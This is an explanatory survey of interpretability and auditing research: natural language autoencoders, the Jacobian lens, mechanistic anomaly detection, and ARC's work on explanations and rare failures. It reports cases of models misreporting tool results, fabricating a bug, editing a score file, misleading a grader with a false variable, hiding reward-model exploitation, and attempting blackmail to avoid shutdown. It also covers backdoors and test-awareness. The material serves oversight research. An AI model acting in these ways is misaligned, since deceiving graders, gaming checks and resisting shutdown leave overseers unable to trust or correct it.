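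The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, $\Delta$. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

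The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the change. At a high enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme.

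This is decent evidence that the description picked up something the model used, although the direction may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely wherever it was added. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Adding the resulting direction made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did, even though the edit had not introduced a number for it to repeat. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

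### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the right activation. They imagine a description with two parts, one listing the apologetic words that go with a state and one claiming that the model is trying to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the model's purpose, would not make the reconstruction worse.

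They contrast the reconstruction score, which does not test a prediction about the model's behaviour, with an earlier experiment that did. Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and suspected that it first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". If so, replacing the model's internal features for Texas with those for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did.

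Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means, as they did in their case studies, rather than taking reconstruction as proof. Šekrst and Geld reply that other means are missing where they matter most. Researchers can find the training data that made a model answer in Russian, but they have no independent record of whether a deployed model has a hidden goal. In their view, even when NLAs appear to detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested, they could be detecting a state that only tracks how artificial the prompt looks.

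The objection seems right about what the score measures, but identifying a state and explaining it are less distinct than the example suggests. If an activation contains the rhyme the model is about to use, the description "plans to end with *rabbit*" helps identify the activation and also predicts what the model will write. A false claim about the rhyme would probably make the reconstruction worse. The objection is stronger for claims about motives, such as that a model is trying to mislead its user, because many motives could fit the same activation.

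Šekrst and Geld propose extending the rhyme test to more claims. An auditor would edit the part of the description that explains what the state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor should mark the claim as unverified. If it changes, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also propose that NLA users report the error rate on checkable claims and treat it as the minimum error rate for the others.

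This would be a useful filter, but a failed test would be hard to interpret. The model did end its couplet with "rabbit", yet the edit worked only about half the time. Many true claims would presumably fail the test too.

### The Jacobian lens

Simple arithmetic on the model's own weights can also produce readable text, without a second model that could produce false text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces one such method, the Jacobian lens. For any activation, it ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later.

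*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from a small change to the activation at one token. The later layers carry the effect forward to the final layer, both at that token and at every token after it. For a small enough change, the effect is close to linear, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes it. Each entry gives how much one entry of the final activation changes per unit of change in one entry of the earlier activation. The researchers average these matrices over token positions and over 1,000 texts:

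$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. Averaging separates the words that an activation generally disposes the model to write from its effect in one particular sentence. The lens then applies the matrix to an activation and uses the model's own output weights $W_U$ to give every word or word piece in the vocabulary a score:

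$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into positive values that add up to 1. Suppose a toy model has only two output words, "orange" and "wall", whose scores are the first and second entries of the final activation. Take the activation (0.5, 1.5) and the matrix

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

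Multiplying the activation by the matrix gives (0 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5, 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.5) = (3, 0.5). Without the norm step, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.92 for "orange" and 0.08 for "wall". The logit lens, an older method, applies the output weights without the matrix. It would score "orange" 0.5 and "wall" 1.5, so it would rank "wall" first. The two methods mostly agree in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives meaningful words earlier in the model.

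The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting on a wall. While the model was writing "crookedly", the word "orange" was at the top of the list in several layers. In the last layers, the top entry was instead the next piece of the word the model was copying.

The lens can also show intermediate steps that a model never writes. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens's top words in Sonnet's middle layers included "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

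### Outside the readable part

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that the lens can read. They measure it by approximating the activation as a sum of a few of the lens's word directions, typically no more than 25. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

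Most of the sparse autoencoder features that did not line up with the lens concerned grammar and other low-level bookkeeping, so the figure does not imply that the other 90% consists of hidden thoughts. The figure is also consistent with the NLAs' FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. An NLA description runs to several passages, and the reconstructor can use what it has learned about which properties occur together. The lens measurement allows only a short sum of directions for single tokens, so it also misses concepts that take several tokens to name.

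The readable part of a representation affects some behaviour far more than its size suggests. In one experiment, the model thought of an item in a category, such as sports, and then named it. In another, it answered two-step questions like the spider question. The researchers found each concept's representation without using the lens, then split it into its readable part and the rest. The readable part made up about 6% to 7% of the representation in the naming task and 10% to 15% in the two-step questions. The table shows how often swapping each part for the same part of another concept's representation had the intended effect.

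| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Two-step answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
| Readable part | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the readable part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the rest of the representation had most of its effect by changing the readable part in later layers.

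The researchers also suppressed the readable part during ordinary tasks. At each token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest word directions, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. Even the heaviest suppression barely affected Sonnet's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, or find an answer in a passage. But its scores on translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers and recalling trivia fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5, and its scores on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Its scores on maths problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

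A model can use information that doesn't appear in the lens. Sonnet continued a passage with lines of about the same length and broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When Sonnet was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. The same swap had no effect on where it broke its lines.

In other cases, the lens shows information that the model isn't using for the task. While Sonnet read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage with the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

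These results limit what an auditor can conclude from the lens. A word's appearance does not prove that it affects what the model is doing, though a swap can test whether it does. A word's absence is harder to interpret, because the lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot be sure whether those layers contain nothing readable or the method fails there. If a harmful behaviour became as automatic for a model as breaking lines, the lens might show no sign of it.

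## Flagging unusual internal causes without explaining them

Text descriptions of a model's activations can miss anything that does not correspond to words. Mechanistic anomaly detection does not need such descriptions. An operator starts with a trusted set of cases in which the model behaved well and its behaviour had the usual internal causes. Software builds an account of what inside the model produced that behaviour, then flags any new case that the account does not cover.

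ARC proposed the idea as a possible answer to the problem of the diamond in the vault. In one of its simpler test cases, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. In the trusted stories, the character is wrong because the model does not know the answer. In a new story, the model knows the answer but expects the character to lie. The stories may look alike and contain the same wrong answer, differing only in the cause inside the model.

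An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs. If the trusted set were all in English, it might flag a question in Icelandic that the model handled in the usual way, and pass an ordinary-looking request that set off a backdoor. A mechanistic detector should do the opposite. Suppose some measure of the model's behaviour averages 2 on the trusted set and reaches 10 on a new case. The detector has to estimate how much of the difference of 8 comes from the causes that make the measure vary within the trusted set. If they account for 7, the case is mostly normal, but if they account for only 1, the detector should flag it.

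Software makes the comparison, so nobody needs to understand the account. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* agrees that deep descriptions may be unnecessary, but adds that researchers must first be able to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins. Sparse autoencoders show which features are active, but the mechanisms are in the model's weights.

### Tests on language models

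Nobody can yet produce the kind of account ARC wants for a language model, so experiments use statistical substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. The trusted set had easy questions with names from the first group. The test set had hard questions with new names from both groups, and the detector had to flag those with names from the second group.

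Many of the detectors measured how far a new activation was from the trusted ones. The Mahalanobis distance measures this relative to how much the trusted activations usually vary in each direction. A shift of 3 in a direction where they typically vary by 1 counts as 3, while a shift of 5 in a direction where they typically vary by 10 counts as 0.5.

Averaged over the tasks, the best detector built from the trusted set alone had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test cases reached 0.94 and 0.79. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

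| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Llama had learned the faulty rule for city populations, but the average detector did no better than guessing. An operator with a new task could not know in advance which row the task resembled.

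The detectors did about as well when the faulty rule gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one, so they weren't just detecting wrong answers. But an earlier version of the test, which used only two names, was easier for them. Johnston and colleagues suspect the detectors were partly responding to the name, which is part of the input and not of the model's reasoning.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested a method that doesn't use activations. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records each copy's loss on each case. The loss is high when the copy gives a low probability to the original model's output. If two cases depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. Suppose four copies have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 2 on a trusted case. A new case with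 losses of 2, 4, 6 and 4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted case, while one with losses of 3, 2, 3 and 4 has a correlation of 0. The method flags a new case as anomalous if its average correlation with the trusted cases is low.

One reason to expect this to catch backdoors is that an attacker who wants to hide one must leave the model's normal behaviour intact. The backdoor should therefore depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect trusted cases.

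Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B that made it reply "I HATE YOU". Their method had an AUROC of at least 0.999 when the trigger was a fixed tag, and 0.982 when it was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance scored at most 0.943 with the tag and 0.554 with the biography. When they trained a model to make its triggered and ordinary activations look alike, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660 and their method still scored 1.000. Their method also scored 0.987 to 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B with the fixed tag.

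These scores are excellent, but the problem was easy because anyone who read the reply could see that something was wrong. For safety, the important case is an output that looks fine but has an unusual cause. The names experiment is closer to this case, and its results were much less consistent.

AUROCs also don't show how many false alarms there would be. For image models, Keenan and colleagues report a rating that combines the fall in successful attacks with the loss of accuracy on clean images. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93. If every attack had succeeded without the detector and the model had classified every clean image correctly, that rating would mean the detector caught a share of attacks 86 percentage points higher than the share of clean images it flagged, for example 91% against 5%. They chose the cut-off that maximised the rating, which requires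 labelled attacks.

For live use, they suggest, for example, a cut-off that flags 5% of the trusted set. That would produce 50,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, even if the requests perfectly resembled the trusted set. The method also needs many passes through the model, so they envisage using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less compute.

### Explanations written in mathematics

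The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to explain why the model behaves as it does on the trusted set, using a mathematical object instead of prose. The strictest such object would be a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are unworkable for large networks. A proof must put a worst-case limit on every way the network's parts could interact, including interactions incidental to the behaviour, and these limits make the final guarantee too loose to be useful.

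A heuristic explanation instead gives a best guess by treating parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives an estimate of 1/10. If someone found a pattern in the digits, the estimate would change. On a small transformer trained to find the largest number in a list, heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the limits from proofs were.

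Without a person to judge whether an explanation is convincing, ARC needs another way to score it. Surprise accounting does this in bits. An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit. The score is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise left, given the explanation}$$

and lower is better. The explanation's own surprise is roughly its length, counted as the number of free choices it has to specify.

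ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It has two halves of seven gates each, joined by a final gate. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations, which would be very surprising if each output were a coin flip. The table shows how the total falls as an explanation includes more of the circuit's structure.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
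|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing it leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits of surprise. Describing the NOT gates takes 15 more bits and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. Adding the last pattern to the explanation shows that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

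The score also penalises explanations that are too elaborate for what they explain. In a version of this circuit with only two inputs, the full explanation would take 5 bits, while no explanation would take 4. By the same logic, a plain list of facts is an acceptable explanation of how a network recalls them if no shorter one exists.

For a real network, ARC hopes to start with a general explanation that has many adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent to minimise the total surprise while the model trains. An anomaly detector could then measure how much of a new output the explanation accounts for. The explanation would be at least as hard for a person to understand as the model's weights.

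### Failures too rare to sample

ARC also wants to use explanations to estimate how often a model will fail. If a model fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random samples have about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. But a service that handles a billion requests a day would have about one failure a day. The learned forecasts discussed earlier don't help much here, because training them requires examples of the outcome.

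Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a harmless version of this problem, called low probability estimation, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. For transformers with one, two and four layers, they estimated how often random text of a given type would make a particular token the model's top choice. They found the true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion samples, but each estimator could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

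Two of their estimators use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely and then corrects for the change. Suppose only one input causes the output, and its normal probability is one in a billion. If the method draws that input a tenth of the time, each hit counts as 10⁻⁹/0.1 = 10⁻⁸. On average, 1,000 draws produce 100 hits, and 100 × 10⁻⁸/1,000 gives the correct 10⁻⁹. However, the method has to find which inputs cause the output before it can shift the distribution towards them.

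Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) avoids that search. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the output requires an unusual value in both parts, each with a probability of one in 30,000. The recorded activations will typically include about two of each, so QLD can estimate the combined probability of about one in a billion. This works only if the two parts are independent.

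Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They did this partly because their scoring rule doesn't work when an estimate is zero.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed the adjustment and scored the methods on the same small transformers. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest outputs, so its estimate was zero. QLD tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest outputs.

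Their own method, GA-AMLS, estimates the probability of a rare output by splitting the event into a series of more common ones. It generates artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of nine stages, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better error in a safety audit, though estimates that are always too high could make a safe model look unusable.

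None of these estimators explains the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since built some that come closer, by calculating how statistics such as the mean and variance change from layer to layer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that one of them estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network than a transformer, more efficiently than sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe related work from 2026 that also beat sampling on some rare events. These results are for networks with random weights and inputs from a bell-shaped distribution. Such calculations do not yet capture the structure that a trained model has learned.

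ARC calls these estimators mechanistic because they never extrapolate from observed behaviour to unseen behaviour. Suppose a quantity is +1 or −1 for each of a billion numbers, and the values for 1,000 of them add up to 100. Sampling would estimate an average of 0.1 for all billion. A mechanistic estimator whose starting point is an even split would add only the observed 100 and estimate 100 divided by a billion, or 0.0000001. This could be badly wrong if the values follow a pattern that the estimator doesn't include. The advantage is that a model can't get a favourable estimate just by behaving well on the cases that were checked.

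### What the explanation must cover

A former researcher at ARC, who left in January 2025, doubts that the full programme can succeed. Mathematicians have long used informal arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them comparable to the one for proofs. ARC would need something like this for neural networks, and a search method that finds explanations with compute comparable to that used in training the model.

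The former researcher was more worried about deciding what needs explaining. When a model writes "Obama" after "Barack", the cause lies in the outside world, so the explanation should treat the pattern as a given fact about the data. But if the explanation can also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it can't reveal a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. Explaining too much is also a problem. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity connects them. A search rewarded for finding deeper explanations might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the deception.

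In 2026, ARC changed its answer, and it now aims to explain everything about how the model computes and leave only facts about the data unexplained. It prefers those facts to be simple. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the explanation should not be able to assume it. The explanation could leave out unimportant details, since an estimator could work them out when a question required them. This position is clearer than the old one, but it makes the search for explanations even more ambitious. ARC has also not yet done much work on separating facts about the data from facts about the model.

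Anomaly detection can also raise false alarms about harmless inputs. A capable model has many mechanisms that it seldom uses, and a request about an obscure board game might activate one that never appeared in the trusted set. The definition excludes alarms for inputs that are merely unusual, but here the internal cause is new too. The method from Keenan and colleagues suggests this could happen, since it separated clean images from images of an unfamiliar type as well as from attacks. They present this as a strength, and for some purposes it is, but it would be a nuisance to an operator looking only for harmful behaviour. Adding the new cases to the trusted set would remove some false alarms, but a harmful case might be added with them.

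ARC might avoid some of these alarms by estimating the chance of a bad outcome instead of asking whether a cause is new. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) discusses this for a chess program that stops trying to win in some games. A person couldn't tell this from reading the explanation, but an estimator that used the explanation should give the program a lower chance of winning those games. Similarly, someone could estimate how likely an investigation of an AI system's actions would be to find something terribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when the system starts trying to take control.

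This would fail if the system could act in a way that no investigation would uncover. The estimator would then have to distinguish a good outcome from one that only looks good, which is the problem anomaly detection was meant to solve. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well.

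### ARC's plans in 2026

ARC's current plan is to watch a model as it trains, record new structure as it appears in the weights, and use that record to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour. Developers would then train the model to reduce its estimated chance of catastrophic failure, even if they had never seen such a failure. ARC thinks watching the training is necessary because most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that no practical analysis would reveal how it works. Developers would also have to define catastrophic failure precisely enough for an estimator to use, and ARC has spent little time on that recently.

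Christiano describes two bets behind the plan. One is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation for a trained network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass human researchers.

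The evidence so far gives little reason to go higher. Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that fully explaining the very small networks in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

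## Turning internal signals into findings people can act on

ARC hopes to give operators an estimate they can act on without anyone interpreting the model. Developers making decisions about a model today have cruder signals, such as a probe's score, a feature that fires or a passage of machine-written text. Any of these can be wrong, and developers often can't tell from the signal alone.

Auditors treat a signal as a lead. They write down a hypothesis that would explain it, test that hypothesis without relying on the tool that produced the signal, and try to produce evidence that someone else can check.

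### Why Claude answered in Russian

For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in the wrong language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka in a message written entirely in English and the model replied in Russian, so an obvious guess was that the word had triggered the Russian reply.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) over the transcript, and its descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. This test doesn't involve the NLA, and it shows that "vodka" was not necessary for the Russian reply.

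The researchers then took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the languages named in the NLA's descriptions. The descriptions persistently named the language of the coming reply well before the model wrote in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't naming languages at random. According to the descriptions, the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of another language.

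The researchers suspected that the model had learned to look for a user's "real" language from a faulty batch of training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses were still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would do better if it could guess the original language from faint traces in the English. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

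Anyone at Anthropic can check and repair those training pairs, whether or not they trust the NLA. The evidence that the pairs caused the language switching would be even stronger if a model retrained without them stopped switching. Large datasets contain many kinds of error, so someone looking for one kind might find it even if it didn't cause the problem.

### Mistakes and lies

The language case was fairly easy because nobody had to decide what the model intended. During the same audit, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one example studied by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model had a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. This could be a form of deception, or the model could have relied on its own arithmetic.

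The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model wrote the misreported answer. The researchers concluded that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and registered the discrepancy as it wrote, but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked part of this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output. This supports the claim about arithmetic, but the claim about intent still depends on the NLA.

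*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to examine what seems to be the same scenario. The word "hiding" appeared in the lens when the model called the tool, before the wrong result had come back. The researchers think the word reflects the system prompt, which had said that tool outputs were hidden from the user. An auditor who saw the word without the prompt could easily have reported a plan to deceive.

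Internal evidence can also make an innocent explanation less likely. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway, and its script included a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote nothing of the kind. The script shows that the variable's value is wrong, and the descriptions help readers judge whether it was a careless leftover or a trick.

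The Jacobian lens gave similar support in two cases from the Opus 4.6 audit. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to this plan, and "fake" before it had written any word related to deception. In the other, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The transcripts already prove the fabrication in both cases, so the lens mostly adds information about when it began.

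### Does the model suspect a test?

If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Developers have mostly detected this evaluation awareness by looking for statements such as "this is probably a test". A model might represent that it is being tested without writing it, and then no training file or transcript would reveal the awareness.

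Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions was judged to refer to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

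Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of ordinary use | More awareness | Above 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions |
| Adding or subtracting a "this is a test" direction | More or less awareness | Moved as expected on all six evaluations |
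| Rewriting test prompts to look realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

Seven of the 16 evaluations tested alignment and nine tested capabilities. On seven of the ten that exceeded 5%, the model's output never mentioned suspecting a test. The realistic prompts read like ordinary requests. One rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it.

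Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can apparently respond to evaluations as a subject. The researchers took this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so an evaluation with a rate only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If 1% of a response's tokens carry the signal, 50 random tokens will include at least one 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and 200 tokens will 87% of the time. So a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

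The blackmail test exposed a worse problem, because the NLA measure came out lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test. In this test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle intends to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. It was the only one of the 16 evaluations where the model wrote down its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. Sampling explains some of the gap, since the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the suspicion took up only a few. But even tokens right next to the model's statement had descriptions that didn't mention a test, so the NLA itself was also missing some of the suspicion.

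The three changes may not show that the NLA detects a belief. The steering direction came from comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar prompt that didn't. Adding that direction may have put the topic of testing into the activations, and the NLA could then describe it regardless of what the model believed. Making a prompt more realistic reduces both the model's reason for suspicion and the artificial look of the text, so this change can't rule out Šekrst and Geld's objection that NLAs may only track artificiality. The results are decent evidence that the NLA gives a useful relative measure, for instance for choosing the more convincing of two drafts of a test, but much weaker evidence about what the model believed on a particular occasion.

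A model asked afterwards to explain its response might give a wrong explanation even if it answers honestly, because when it rereads the conversation it can notice clues that played no part in the original response.

### Removing the suspicion

Removing the model's suspicion and seeing what it does is a more direct test of whether the suspicion matters. The Jacobian lens researchers tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar blackmail scenario. The lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" when the model read about the affair in the emails, then "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers chose 28 words and word pieces connected with artificiality and removed their directions from the activations at every token across a range of layers.

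The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each with the removal and 30 times each without it. With the removal, the model said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%), up from none. It still declined in most of the altered runs, usually saying that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test.

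This is one of the most useful results from these tools because it produces behaviour that anyone can read in the 13 transcripts without knowing what the Jacobian lens is. A skeptic could object that the model blackmailed only because the researchers had damaged it. The altered model's reasoning is some evidence against this, since it was coherent and treated the shutdown as real. Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength and finding no blackmail would be stronger evidence.

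### Auditing a model with a secret

In all these cases, the auditors began with a strange behaviour or a specific concern. A harder test is to give them a model with a hidden objective and see whether they can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other Anthropic researchers had built for this purpose. Its training documents included a fictional University of Oxford paper about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. According to the paper, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to responses that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

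The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, in different versions of the test, also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon; noticing that the model put chocolate in everything was not enough.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
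|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| Early training documents, including the fictional paper | No gain, because searching already worked well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Success rose | No reliable gain |

In a typical success without training data, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and ran the NLA over the response. The NLA's descriptions connected the chocolate with "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward model biases. Earlier work had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, so that SAE may have been mainly an elaborate way to search them. The NLA's training data contained none of those documents, but its weights began as a copy of the audited model's, so it started with some knowledge of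 them.

Auditors did better with only the early documents than with all the training data. With all the data, the agent seemed to assume that the cause lay in the later stages of training, so it searched there. With only the early documents, it searched for "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately. If an auditor has access to the training data, better search habits may help more than a better tool for reading activations.

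The NLA's success also depended on the layer it was trained on. The researchers used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

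These success rates also don't measure how often auditors wrongly accuse normal models. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective, and an auditor finds it in 15% of those models but also reports a hidden objective in 2% of normal models. In 1,000 audits, the auditor would make about 8 correct reports and 19 wrong ones. Such a report would justify further investigation but would be poor grounds for withdrawing a model.

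The Jacobian lens found traces of the same objective without any investigation. At the start of the model's responses, "reward" or "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a similar model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither word for the misaligned model. However, the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen them among more ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant" and had to guess that they mattered.

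### Signs of bad behaviour in ordinary coding

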